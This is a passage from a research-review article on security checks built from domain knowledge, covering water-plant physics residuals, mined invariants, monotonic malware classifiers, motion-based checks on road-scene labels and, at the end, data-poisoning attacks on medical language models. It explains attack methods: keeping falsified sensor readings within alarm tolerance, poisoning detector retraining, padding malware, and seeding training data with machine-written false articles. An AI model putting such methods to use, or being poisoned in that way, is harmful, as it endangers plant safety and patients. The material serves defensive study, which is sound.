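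The team also tried reducing the 22 features to three scores, one for each principle. The table shows results for a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees. About one in five test records was an attack. The last two columns are calculated from the published results, with the final column based on an assumed rate of 100 attacks per million connections.

| Features | Accuracy | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision with rare attacks |
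|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 78 | 99.87% | 99.71% | 0.09% | 10% |
| 22 chosen with the principles | 99.73% | 99.45% | 0.20% | 5% |
| Three scores | 95.11% | 79.85% | 1.15% | 0.7% |

Using 22 features has a negligible effect on accuracy but more than doubles the false-positive rate, so a network with 1,000,000 connections a day would have nearly 2,000 false alarms instead of about 860. Islam and colleagues consider the loss negligible. Whether clearer explanations justify the extra false alarms depends on how much time the explanations save on each alarm, which the team did not measure.

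They also tested whether domain knowledge helps with unfamiliar attacks by removing each of 14 attack types from the training data in turn and checking whether the detector could still recognise it. With the 22 features instead of all 78, the detector caught a smaller share of eight types, the same share of four and a larger share of two. One of those two was SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. Only the version with 22 features caught it, which the team presents as evidence that domain knowledge helps with unknown attacks. However, the test data contained just one SQL injection, and with naive Bayes, a simpler classifier, only the version with all 78 features caught it.

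Naive Bayes using only the three scores caught every example of eight unfamiliar types of attack, but in the main test it also flagged about 48% of harmless traffic.

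## A water-treatment plant checked against physics

The premise that harmful acts must break a rule of the domain is much more likely to hold for industrial plants than for network protocols. Someone who falsifies the level of a water tank is tightly constrained, because any change in the level must be explained by water flowing in or out.

Many studies of this question use the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working plant in Singapore. iTrust, a security research centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, built it for experiments. According to iTrust's *Secure Water Treatment (SWaT)*, it opened in March 2015 and treats about 19 litres of water a minute in six stages:

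1. A tank stores the raw water.
2. Pumps add chemicals that disinfect the water and adjust its acidity.
3. Fine membranes filter out solids and bacteria.
4. Ultraviolet lamps destroy the remaining chlorine.
5. Reverse osmosis removes dissolved impurities.
6. Tanks hold the clean water and the rejected water, which the plant uses to wash the membranes.

Each stage has a controller, a small industrial computer that reads the sensors and switches the pumps and valves.

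### Eleven days of recordings

In December 2015, the plant ran continuously for 11 days, seven of them normally and four under attack. Goh, Adepu and colleagues (2017) published the data in *A Dataset to Support Research in the Design of Secure Water Treatment*. The dataset has 946,722 rows, one per second, each with values from 51 sensors and actuators (devices such as pumps and valves). The sensors measure levels, flows, pressures and water chemistry.

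The team launched 36 attacks by altering data on the plant's network, and 26 of them targeted a single device. In one, they shut off the pump that empties the first tank and held the tank's level reading at 700 mm for 12 minutes to make it overflow. In another, they raised the level reading of the third-stage tank to 1,100 mm. The controller then pumped water out while the real level fell below the tank's low mark, which could eventually have damaged the pumps.

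Goh and colleagues released the data because most public datasets covered only network traffic, and some of the others contained accidental patterns that gave the attacks away. Because SWaT's recordings are labelled and come from real equipment, researchers have used them to compare many detectors. *Between Zeros and Ones* (2026) points out that testing is still concentrated on a few public datasets, so a detector's good score may partly reflect the peculiarities of one plant. Counts of the attacks in the SWaT recordings also differ. iTrust now gives 41, and some studies count 35 continuous periods of attack.

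### The level of one tank

Suppose that water enters a tank at a rate Q_in and leaves at a rate Q_out. Over a time step Δt, the volume changes by (Q_in − Q_out)Δt. If the sides are vertical and the base has area A, dividing by A gives the change in level, so the next level should be

h(t + 1) = h(t) + (Q_in − Q_out) Δt / A.

The residual is the sensor's reading minus this prediction. For example, if a tank has a base of 1.5 square metres, with 1.5 litres flowing in each second and nothing flowing out, the level should rise by 1 mm per second. If the sensor read 600 mm five seconds ago and still reads 600 mm, the prediction is 605 mm and the residual is −5 mm, so either a sensor is wrong or water is escaping.

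Like the specification for fingerd, this equation describes correct behaviour without listing any attacks. In one of the recorded SWaT attacks, the level reading of the third-stage tank fell by 1 mm per second while the flow meters showed the tank filling. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tank balance catches this attack. The paper's second kind of rule, that no water should flow when a pump is off, catches an attack in which the main pump was off but the standby pump kept the water moving.

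Real sensors are noisy, so residuals are rarely zero. The simplest test sounds an alarm when a single residual exceeds a fixed limit. A cumulative-sum alarm also responds to small errors that persist. It keeps a running score

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + |r(t)| − b)

and sounds when S exceeds a threshold. The allowance b is a little larger than the average residual in normal operation, so the score keeps falling back towards zero. Here is an invented example with b = 0.2 mm and a threshold of 1 mm, in which false readings begin in the fourth second.

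| Second | Size of residual (mm) | Score S (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 1.2 (alarm) |

A test that allowed single residuals of up to 0.5 mm would have stayed silent throughout.

### Lies within the tolerance

The main objection to such checks is that an attacker who knows the tolerance can stay inside it. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes an attack on a tank at SWaT. The tank has a low mark at 500 mm and a high mark at 800 mm, where the controller closes the inlet valve. It overflows at 1,100 mm, 300 mm above the high mark. The other numbers in this example are invented.

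Suppose the tank fills at 1 mm per second from the low mark, and the plant uses the simple test with a limit of 0.5 mm per second. The attacker makes the reading rise by only 0.5 mm per second. Each prediction starts from the previous reading, which is already false, so the residual never exceeds 0.5 mm even though the total error keeps growing. After 600 seconds the reading reaches 800 mm and the valve closes, but the real level is by then 1,100 mm, which leaves no headroom.

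The cumulative-sum alarm in the table would catch this attack in four seconds. The attacker can avoid raising the score by making the reading fall behind the real level by only 0.2 mm per second. The reading then reaches the high mark after 375 seconds, when the real level is 875 mm, and nothing spills. But the 75 mm error remains, and the attacker can add to it while the tank empties and refills. If the tank also empties at 1 mm per second, it overflows during the third filling, after about 27 minutes.

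So the better alarm gives the operator 27 minutes instead of 10. A smaller allowance would give more time but cause more false alarms. A second level gauge that the attacker can't reach would expose the error much sooner, because the difference between the two readings would keep growing.

### Damage instead of detection

Urbina and colleagues argue that the usual measures of a detector are useless against this attacker, who by definition is never detected, so recall would always be zero. They propose measuring how far an undetected attacker can push the plant in a given time and plotting this against the average time between false alarms. The better of two detectors allows less damage for the same frequency of false alarms. Operators can also understand "one false alarm every three hours" more easily than a false-positive rate, whose meaning depends on how often the detector makes a decision.

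The researchers tried 20 undetected attacks on the tank, averaging about 40 minutes each. With the simple test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the limit was so tight that false alarms became very frequent. The cumulative-sum alarm prevented any spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

The team considers that tolerable, but it amounts to eight or nine false alarms a day for a single tank. The estimate is based on only eight hours of normal operation, or about three false alarms. Because each attack ended when the false reading reached the high mark, the result doesn't cover an attacker who carries the error over from one filling to the next.

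The stage that controls acidity was harder to protect because its chemistry is harder to model than a tank. A simple linear model with a cumulative-sum alarm caught every ordinary attack the team launched. But an attacker who adapted to a more detailed linear model could still push the water below pH 5, acidic enough to damage the membranes, in less than three minutes. With the best nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes.

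An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can make all the readings match the predictions while doing anything to the plant. Controlling only one pump is less useful, because the attacker can't predict its exact effect on sensors that still report correctly. Urbina and colleagues also studied traffic from a large American water facility with more than 100 controllers. When an attacker falsified one of two closely related signals, models that combined both signals restricted the attacker more than separate models did. This suggests checking many relations across the whole plant.

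### Thousands of rules from five days of data

Engineers usually derive such relations from a plant's design, which is slow. Feng, Palleti and colleagues (2019), in *A Systematic Framework to Generate Invariants for Anomaly Detection*, instead generated them from recordings of SWaT's normal operation. Their program first turns each row of data into simple statements. Some record the state of a pump or valve, and others record how fast a sensor's value is changing or whether it is above a level at which some device normally switches. The program then searches for rules of the form "whenever X is true, Y is true" that hold without exception and apply often enough that coincidence is unlikely.

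The team mined thousands of rules from five days of data and used another two days of data to choose how strict the search should be. The table compares two sets of mined rules with the 38 rules available from SWaT's design, and with a neural network that predicts the next sensor readings and raises an alarm when the actual readings differ too much from its predictions. The table includes results for the network at two alarm thresholds.

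| Detector | Attack readings flagged | Normal readings flagged | Types of attack detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 design rules | 75.9% | 0.51% | 15 of 36 |
| 5,805 mined rules | 70.9% | 0.03% | 15 of 36 |
| 17,737 mined rules | 78.8% | 0.12% | 31 of 36 |
| Neural network, high threshold | 7.3% | 0.04% | 6 of 36 |
| Neural network, low threshold | 62.1% | 0.57% | 9 of 36 |

At one reading per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.51% means about 440 false flags a day and 0.12% means about 100, though many would come in clusters. Mined rules can fit the equipment more closely than design rules. At WADI, a neighbouring water-distribution testbed, a design rule required a certain valve to be off when a level was below 60, and it caused 55 false alarms. The mined version, with a limit of 59.04, caused none. About 65% of the mined SWaT rules link stages that aren't next to each other, which none of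 the design rules do.

The last column uses a lenient criterion, counting a type of attack as detected if the detector flags its readings at more than five times the false-positive rate. For the larger set of mined rules, that threshold is just over 0.6% of readings, or about four seconds of a ten-minute attack. Averaged across attack types with equal weight, this set flagged only 49% of attack readings.

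Other detection counts are much lower. Nijsse and colleagues cite an audit in which mined rules flagged only 13 to 16 of the 36 attacks. In their own tests, five rules detected 12 of 35 attacks and nine rules detected 20. Rules miss attacks on unmetered parts of the plant and attacks whose effects are no larger than normal noise.

Feng and colleagues argue that their rules can catch slow attacks, because the accumulated error will probably break some rule eventually. For example, a false tank level may drift past the point at which a valve has always opened. This is an advantage over checking one tank's residual, but they didn't test the rules against an attacker who knew them and could falsify other readings to match.

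Mined rules also depend more on the data than a law of physics does. A single false record can be enough to remove a rule, as with the learned network rules. Feng and colleagues assume clean data, and suggest collecting it while the plant is cut off from the company's wider network.

### Detectors that learn normal operation

Many other detectors contain no explicit rules. One example is the autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal readings. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations of readings badly, and a large error raises an alarm.

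Such detectors can learn some of the plant's physics without anyone writing it down. In *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019) found that replaying old, normal readings works badly for an attacker who controls less than 95% of the values, because the mismatch between replayed and live values causes more alarms. But the team then designed attacks that falsified some of the readings while preserving the relations between them. These attacks misled three kinds of neural network, and the team demonstrated them in real time on an industrial testbed.

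Operators often retrain learned detectors because pumps wear and sensors drift. Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* that an attacker can exploit this by sending false signals from corrupted sensors during retraining, so that the detector gradually learns to accept a later attack as normal.

Even randomly chosen contamination in the training data can badly weaken an anomaly detector. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, added random attack readings to supposedly normal SWaT training data. Of the 11 detectors they tested, a type of autoencoder did best on clean data, with an F1 score of 0.88. Its score fell to 0.44 when they added attack readings equal to 1% of the normal data. Principal component analysis, a much simpler statistical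 method, started at 0.81 and never lost more than 0.05, even when the added readings equalled 10% of the normal data. The attack readings were not optimised to do harm, so this is probably not the worst case.

A detector that is never retrained has the opposite problem. In *Where Does Detection Fail?*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set the alarm level so that only 1% of SWaT's normal training readings triggered it. In the later recordings, four neural detectors raised false alarms on 78% to 80% of normal readings. GeCo, which automatically derives a model of the process from normal data, did so on 1.3%. Shi, Xiang and colleagues don't identify the cause, but SWaT's chemical sensors may be partly responsible. Nijsse and colleagues left these sensors out of their detector because the sensors' baselines had shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings.

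Shi and colleagues also tried updating the description of normal behaviour every hour, pausing whenever alarms were frequent. This helped three neural detectors considerably at WADI but made GeCo much worse at SWaT. The chance that GeCo scored a random attack reading higher than a random normal one fell from 89% to 52%, barely better than guessing. The updates used the previous 12 hours of data, and one SWaT attack lasted about 10 hours, so GeCo may have learned the attack as normal behaviour.

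Explicit rules can protect the training data of a learned detector. Nijsse and colleagues studied plants that jointly train a detector without sharing their data. Each plant must prove that at most 1% of its readings break the physical rules. In their tests, this check rejected none of 25 honest datasets. With nine rules, it prevented 78% of the loss in detection that poisoning would have caused, even though the attacker adjusted the poisoned data to satisfy the rules. That estimate has a wide uncertainty range (57% to 97%). The check also accepts real recordings rearranged in a false order, because almost every row in them obeys the physical rules.

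### Relations proposed by a language model

To reduce the expert work, Mohammadi Ruzbahani, Yazdinejad and Karimipour (2026), in *PIA*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a description of a water network and tools for testing equations on normal data. The model proposed relations, such as how much a pump should raise the pressure at a given flow, and discarded or revised those that fitted the data badly. This produced a fixed list of about 20 equations that can be checked without the language model. A session took a little over three minutes.

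On the test attacks, these equations flagged 87% of attack readings, while the best of six statistical and neural detectors flagged 35% at similar precision. The difference came mainly from attacks that hid their effects behind replayed or shifted readings. In one, the false readings from a pumping station contradicted live pressures at the station next to it. The equations flagged 19% of the readings in another attack, which altered a tank level only in the data sent to the controller, while the level reported to the operators stayed in its normal range.

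Testing against data was essential. The F1 score fell from 0.88 to 0.60 when the language model wrote equations from the description alone. It was still 0.86 when the model had the data but no description, and the sensors had meaningless names. General knowledge of pumps and tanks apparently helped a great deal, but only after the model had checked which relations held in this network.

The network was simulated, and its attackers had not adapted to these equations. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) gives reason for caution about simulators. Blakely tested 11 other detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real facility that circulates liquid sodium, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% in both. In the simulation, traditional statistical detectors caught six of seven disturbances perfectly. At the real facility, detection rates changed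 unevenly across detectors, and neural detectors did worst.

### When the plant changes

Conservation of mass holds however a plant is altered, but the numbers and assumptions in a particular rule may become wrong. If an operator replaces a pump with one that moves 20% more water, a rule based on the old flow fails immediately, while the tank balance still holds because the flow meter records the new rate. Adding a pipe without a meter would break the balance too, since water would enter or leave the tank unrecorded.

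Some industries also have fewer stable relations than water treatment. In a boiler and steam-turbine testbed, Nijsse and colleagues' program found only three weak rules, and the check accepted every set of data, false or not. *Sherlock* (2025), a power-grid dataset, includes harmless switching operations that drastically change the grid's behaviour for long periods. A rule mined before such an operation may raise alarms for hours afterwards.

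Who maintains the rules depends on where they come from. Engineers have to revise design rules by hand. At SWaT, according to *Gamifying Education and Research on ICS Security* (2017), researchers put such checks inside each controller, next to the code that runs the pumps. Changing a rule there means reprogramming the controller, so the job falls to the plant's control engineers. An intruder who can reprogram the controller could also remove the check.

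Mined rules need less expertise, but they require new, trustworthy data after the plant is altered. Feng and colleagues warn that recordings which cover only part of a plant's normal operation can cause many false alarms. The operator must wait for the altered plant to go through its full range of behaviour, and be sure that nobody is attacking it during that time. A short list of equations like the one in *PIA* is easier to repair, because an engineer can see which equation failed and replace only that one. However, Mohammadi Ruzbahani and colleagues haven't tested such repairs. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of the field, lists as an unsolved problem how to adapt rules to a changing system without weakening its security.

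In December 2023, iTrust recorded another 105 hours of normal operation at SWaT, with the plant connected to WADI for most of that time. Researchers could measure how long rules last by running those mined from the 2015 data on this recording and counting how many still hold.

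## Malware and road-scene classifiers with built-in rules

A malware classifier decides whether a program is malicious, and a road-scene classifier identifies what is in the images from a self-driving car's camera. Both learn from examples, which may not teach them facts that any expert knows. For example, adding harmless files to a virus doesn't make the virus harmless, and pedestrians don't travel at 40 miles per hour. Designers can build such facts into a classifier as rules or check its answers against them. How much this improves security depends on whether attackers who know the rules can get around them.

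### Tests by an attacker who knows the defence

The most informative test of a defence is an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that the tester has to design a new attack if the defender changes the defence.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, showed how much the attacker's knowledge matters. They tested ten detectors that try to recognise images altered to fool a classifier. One had learned from examples of altered images, and it caught 98.5% of attacks on a classifier of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know it was there. An attacker who did know could include the detector D in the search for a misleading change δ:

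minimise ‖δ‖ subject to C(x + δ) = the attacker's chosen answer and D(x + δ) = "ordinary".

This attack succeeded on every image, with changes only about 10% larger than before. The 98.5% figure therefore measured how well the detector recognised a familiar attack and didn't show how hard the detector was to evade. Against attackers who knew the defence, five of the ten detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little and two helped only on simple images.

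By 2020, nearly all new defences came with some kind of adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences and explained why the original tests had missed the defences' weaknesses. Many of those tests had reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Others had searched for inputs that scored highly on a poor measure of success, so even a perfect search could have failed. The new attacks used well-known tools and were simpler than the ones they replaced. A failed adaptive attack may therefore mean only that the tester didn't try hard enough. In 2025, researchers reached a similar conclusion about language models after attacks tailored to each defence defeated most of the published defences they tested.

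A mathematical guarantee is stronger evidence than any number of failed attacks, because it covers every attack of a certain kind, including those nobody has tried.

### Malware scores that can only rise

Malware classifiers typically look at thousands of features of a program, such as the files it opens and the software libraries it uses. An ordinary classifier treats some features as evidence that a program is harmless because they are common in harmless programs. Attackers exploit this by padding malware with harmless content. Microsoft describes a demonstration in which researchers got well-known malicious programs past a machine-learning detector by appending text from a computer game.

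Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, proposed a classifier whose score can never fall when a program gains features. Let x be the list of a program's features, and write x ≤ x′ if every feature is at least as high in x′ as in x. A classifier f is monotonic if x ≤ x′ always implies f(x) ≤ f(x′). The proof that padding fails takes two lines:

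1. An attacker who only adds features to x produces a program x′ with x ≤ x′.
2. So f(x′) ≥ f(x), and if f(x) was high enough to raise an alarm, f(x′) is too.

This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier. The following example uses invented weights. A program encrypts a user's files and hides its code with a tool called a packer. The attacker then adds an unused graphics library and text from a game.

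| Feature | Ordinary weight | Monotonic weight |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypts many files | 3 | 2.5 |
| Uses a packer | 1 | 1 |
| Contains a game's text | −2 | 0 |
| Uses a graphics library | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| Constant | −2.5 | −2.5 |

Before the padding, the ordinary classifier's sum is 3 + 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, which gives a malware probability of 0.82. The padding lowers the sum to −2 and the probability to 0.12, so the program evades detection. The monotonic classifier's probability starts at 0.73, and the padding raises it to 0.75. Incer and colleagues used 1,000 small decision trees instead of a weighted sum, but the constraint works the same way.

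The team used domain knowledge to choose the features, working out which ones an attacker could easily change and in which direction. Any program can open extra files, for example, but ransomware can't avoid reading and writing the files it encrypts. File operations therefore suit a monotonic classifier, but network addresses don't, because an attacker can easily switch to another server. The team kept eight of the 13 feature categories in an earlier classifier.

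The team had to invert some features, such as digital signatures. Anyone can strip a signature from a program, but a malware author would struggle to get one from a trusted company. The team therefore used the absence of each trusted company's signature as a feature, so removing a signature can only raise the score.

### The cost in accuracy

Incer and colleagues tested the method on 1.1 million programs submitted between 2011 and 2014 to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. For each of five dates, they trained a classifier on scans from before that date and tested it on the next 40,000 scans. This is more realistic than mixing old and new programs, because a real classifier has to judge malware that appears after it was trained.

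| Classifier | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 74.6% | 0.9% |
| Monotonic, chosen features | 61.9% | 1.0% |

The team calls the drop of about 13 percentage points the cost of security. The drop combines the effects of removing features and imposing the constraint, which the experiment doesn't separate. The false-positive rate is also high for everyday use, where nearly all programs are harmless.

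A defender can avoid most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging any program that either one flags. One such combination caught 73% of malware with a false-positive rate of 1.1%, compared with 74% and 0.9% for the ordinary classifier alone on the same test data. The monotonic classifier caught 56% of the malware, and padding can't hide those programs from it. An attacker could still use padding to hide the 17% that only the ordinary classifier caught.

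Microsoft uses the same arrangement. It added its first monotonic models to its antivirus service in late 2018, alongside its ordinary ones, and later had three in use. They catch less malware overall than the ordinary models, but one of them blocks malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month that no other model catches. Microsoft gives no false-positive rate, so it is unclear how much this extra protection disrupts customers by blocking harmless files.

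*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies monotonic models to logs of what a program does as it runs. Each new line in the log can raise the estimated probability that the program is malicious, but never lower it. Harmless actions after an alarm therefore can't cancel it, which makes the method suitable for monitoring programs on a user's computer.

### Changes the guarantee doesn't cover

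The guarantee applies only to malware that the classifier would have caught before the attacker changed it. The monotonic classifier missed 38% of the malware even without padding.

An attacker can also remove suspicious features, and might do so by getting the same result with a different library or by no longer using a packer. Incer and colleagues expect such changes to take a lot of effort or risk breaking the malware, but they didn't measure how much effort. Some of their features come from running the program in a sandbox, an isolated test computer. Malware that detects the sandbox can stay inactive there and attack later on a real machine, which removes many features with little effort.

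Signatures are another weak point. According to Microsoft, criminals have impersonated real businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and the LockerGoga ransomware of 2019 carried a valid signature. The Berkeley classifier counts only signatures from a short list of well-known companies in a file's favour, so most fraudulent certificates wouldn't help an attacker, but one in the name of a listed company would lower the malware's score. Microsoft's monotonic models avoid this weakness by ignoring signatures.

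The guarantee also does not keep a classifier up to date. A monotonic classifier trained on data up to March 2013 caught 57% of malware at first, but only 44% in June 2014, and its false-positive rate rose from 1.0% to 4.6%. The classifier therefore needs regular retraining, and Incer and colleagues assume that nobody has poisoned the training data.

### Objects that don't move like their labels

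No such guarantee exists for road scenes, where an attacker can change an image in countless ways. An attacker might mount a screen on the back of a car and show a pattern that makes the software in the car behind label the first car a person. The car behind might then brake hard on a motorway. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, designed PercepGuard to catch such errors by checking whether an object's movement fits its label.

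A self-driving car's object detector draws a box around each object in every video frame and labels it. A tracker links each object's boxes across frames into a track. PercepGuard feeds the position, height and width of each box in the track to a recurrent neural network, which processes the sequence one step at a time and predicts what kind of object would produce that track. If the prediction differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

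Five frames were enough for a reliable prediction. The paper gives this as 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second, but the recordings it used had five frames per second, so five frames covered about a second of movement.

PercepGuard uses domain knowledge more loosely than a monotonic classifier does. Its network learned from recorded traffic how a person moves, rather than being given written rules. The boxes it examines also come from the same camera and detector that the attacker is trying to fool. On real recordings of normal driving, its false-positive rate is 5%, so a car that tracked 200 objects on a journey would raise about ten false alarms. Braking or handing control to the driver each time could be dangerous.

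### What adaptive attackers achieved

PercepGuard detected at least 99.6% of successful mislabellings by attackers who didn't know about it. Man and colleagues then designed attacks that tried to fool both the object detector and PercepGuard. For instance, to pass a car off as a person, an attacker has to change its label and make its box tall and narrow. The table shows how often PercepGuard detected the attacks that changed the label. The patches are part of a 416 by 416 pixel image.

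| Test | What the attacker could change | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Real recordings, boxes only | Patch of 20 × 20 pixels | 98.7% |
| | Patch of 40 × 40 pixels | 90.3% |
| | Patch of 60 × 60 pixels | 85.7% |
| | More than half the image, using a projector | 42.4% |
| Simulated driving, boxes and speeds | Patch of 60 × 60 pixels | 99.4% |
| | The same patch and the car's own speed sensor | 85.3% |
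| | The same patch, the speed sensor and the lidar | 72.7% |

A patch of 60 by 60 pixels would cover the back of most cars in the recordings. The projector attack was much more effective because it let the attacker move the boxes as well as reshape them.

In the simulated tests, PercepGuard also received the car's own speed and the object's speed relative to it. This should help a great deal, because an object that stays a fixed distance ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour must be moving just as fast, so it can't be a pedestrian. With the speeds, PercepGuard detected 96.9% of the attacks that altered a large part of the simulated image. But Man and colleagues compared real recordings without speeds to simulated driving with them, so the difference in data may explain some of the improvement.

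The speed sensor mattered more than the lidar, which measures distances with a laser. An attacker who controlled the camera and the lidar escaped detection only about 2% of the time. The lidar adds little because a growing box already shows that an object is getting closer, but the boxes alone can't show the car's own speed.

The team also drove two vehicles around a car park and a campus street, displaying attacks on a 40-inch screen or with a projector. PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 attacks. The two it missed showed pictures of people while both vehicles were moving at 2 miles per hour. Pedestrians can move at that speed, so these attacks broke no rule that PercepGuard could check, much like a false tank level kept within the tolerance. The misses matter less than they would at high speed because a driver has more time to react.

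PercepGuard detected every adaptive attack tested on the road, but the screen was big enough only for the smallest patch in the table. Man and colleagues estimate that a screen big enough for the largest might cost $40,000. They focused on false labels, so the results don't show how well PercepGuard would cope with an attack that makes a car disappear from the detector's output, leaving no label to check.

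Later systems check more than how an object's bounding box moves. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks an object's estimated component parts, and reports that adaptive attackers needed changes 30 times stronger than in earlier attacks on object tracking. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines several kinds of reasoning about an object and is designed to run fast enough for a moving car. Other recent designs compare an object's movement with the detector's internal features and look for unnatural jitter in its box. They rely on the same idea, that an attacker can change how an object looks more easily than how it moves.

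### Conditions for a stop sign

Experts can list the features that each type of traffic sign must have. In *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021) combined an ordinary sign classifier with smaller detectors for such features. Some detect features that are sufficient to identify a type of sign, and others detect features that are necessary for it. An octagonal shape is both for a stop sign, because all stop signs are octagons and no other signs are.

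Suppose the question is whether an image shows a stop sign, and let o be 1 for yes and 0 for no. The main classifier answers s∗, the detectors of sufficient conditions answer sᵢ, and the detectors of necessary conditions answer sⱼ. The probability of each answer is

P(o | s) = exp[b_o + w∗ 1(o = s∗) + Σ wᵢ 1(sᵢ ⇒ o) + Σ wⱼ 1(o ⇒ sⱼ)] / Z.

Here 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. An implication A ⇒ B is false only when A is true and B is false. The weights w set how much each source counts, b_o can make one answer more likely from the start, and Z makes the two probabilities add up to 1.

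In this example, stickers on a stop sign cause the main classifier to output "no", but the shape detectors still detect an octagon. The following sums use invented weights and b_o = 0.

| Term | Weight | Added for "stop sign" | Added for "not a stop sign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the main classifier | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| If it is an octagon, it is a stop sign | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| If it is a stop sign, it is an octagon | 3 | 3 | 3 |
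| Total | | 6 | 5 |

The probability of a stop sign is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁵), or 0.73, so the shape detectors outweigh the classifier. If the classifier instead misclassified a round speed-limit sign as a stop sign, and the detectors found no octagon, the same weights would give a stop sign a probability of 0.27.

The weights are learned in training. The main classifier is almost always right on ordinary images, so normal training would have given it nearly all the weight. Gürel and colleagues therefore flipped its answers at random in some training examples to imitate attacks, which made the system rely on the detectors too.

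They tested the system on 12 types of sign, with one sufficient and one necessary condition for each. Six types have a unique border. The other six needed detectors for what is on the sign, such as the number in a speed limit.

| Test | Main classifier alone | With the conditions |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Stickers on stop signs | 5.0% | 87.5% |
| Each pixel changed by up to 8 levels out of 255 | 43.1% | 71.8% |
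| Each pixel changed by up to 32 levels out of 255 | 3.6% | 26.1% |

The sticker test used only 40 images, and the conditions raised the number of correct answers from 2 to 35. The team added the stickers digitally, which leaves out the effects of distance and viewing angle. The team also tried 11 assumptions about how common attacks would be and reported the best results for each kind of attack, so the reported gains are probably somewhat larger than a real user would see.

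Without any conditions, a classifier trained to resist small patches did slightly better on the stickers, with 36 correct out of 40. But its accuracy was only 28.8% when pixels changed by up to 8 levels. Adding the conditions raised its scores to 40 out of 40 and 68.0%. The conditions may therefore be useful mainly because they help against several kinds of attack at once, while training against one kind often does little against others.

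### Attacks on every part at once

Gürel and colleagues also proved that more conditions can make the system more reliable. In a simplified case, there are n detectors of each kind, each with a probability α of giving a correct signal and ε of giving a false one. The system's accuracy is then at least

1 − exp[−2n(α − ε)²].

With α = 0.8, ε = 0.2 and n = 5, this is about 97%, even if attacks always fool the main classifier. However, the proof assumes that the detectors make mistakes independently. An adaptive attacker would try to make them all fail together, for example with a sticker that confuses the main classifier and hides the corners of the octagon.

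The experiments didn't include such an attack. The attacks in the table used full knowledge of the main classifier but didn't target the shape detectors. Gürel and colleagues also attacked a copy that they had trained to imitate the whole system's answers, and the conditions still helped, but a copy may not share all the original's weaknesses. They didn't attack the complete system directly because the usual methods can't calculate how to change the image when a system includes steps such as cutting the sign out of its background. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard way around this problem, which is to replace each such step with a smooth approximation when calculating the change and then test the changed image on the real system. Until someone tries this, the 87.5% result, which comes from attacks on the main classifier, doesn't show how well the system would resist an attacker who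 knows that it checks for octagons.

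## A poisoned medical model checked against a knowledge graph

An expert can list the necessary features of a stop sign in a few lines, but a medical knowledge graph may need hundreds of thousands of links between drugs, diseases and symptoms to cover even part of the field. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models and then used such a graph to check the models' output, testing both an attack and a defence based on domain knowledge.

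### False articles in the Pile

Alber and colleagues simulated an attack on the Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models. Some of its sources, such as the medical database PubMed, have peer reviewers or moderators, while others accept text from almost anyone. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4% of the medical concepts in the dataset come from these open sources. The exposure may be greater, because Alber's team counted Wikipedia as moderated, although well-timed vandalism can get into its snapshots.

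The team used GPT-3.5 to write the poison, false medical articles in the style of research papers. GPT-3.5 produced 150,000 of them within 24 hours, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, and each batch of 50,000 cost less than $100. NYU Langone, the hospital where the team works, described one example, a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

The first seven models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 31.4 billion tokens, according to the paper's supplement. One trained on clean data, while false articles about general medicine, medications or neurosurgery made up 0.5% or 1% of the training text for each of the other six. The team then tried much smaller proportions of vaccine misinformation, and trained models with 4 billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens.

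To measure harm, the team gave each model a few words, such as the name of a disease followed by "treatment", and let it write the rest. Clinicians judged whether the passages could harm a patient. The poisoned models produced more harmful text about both the targeted topics and other medical topics, according to TechSpot.

The lowest dose that significantly increased harm in the 4-billion-parameter model was 0.001% of tokens, or about one million tokens in 2,000 articles. It raised harmful content by 4.8%. This probably means percentage points, because reviewers who read only hundreds of passages could hardly have detected a relative rise of 4.8%.

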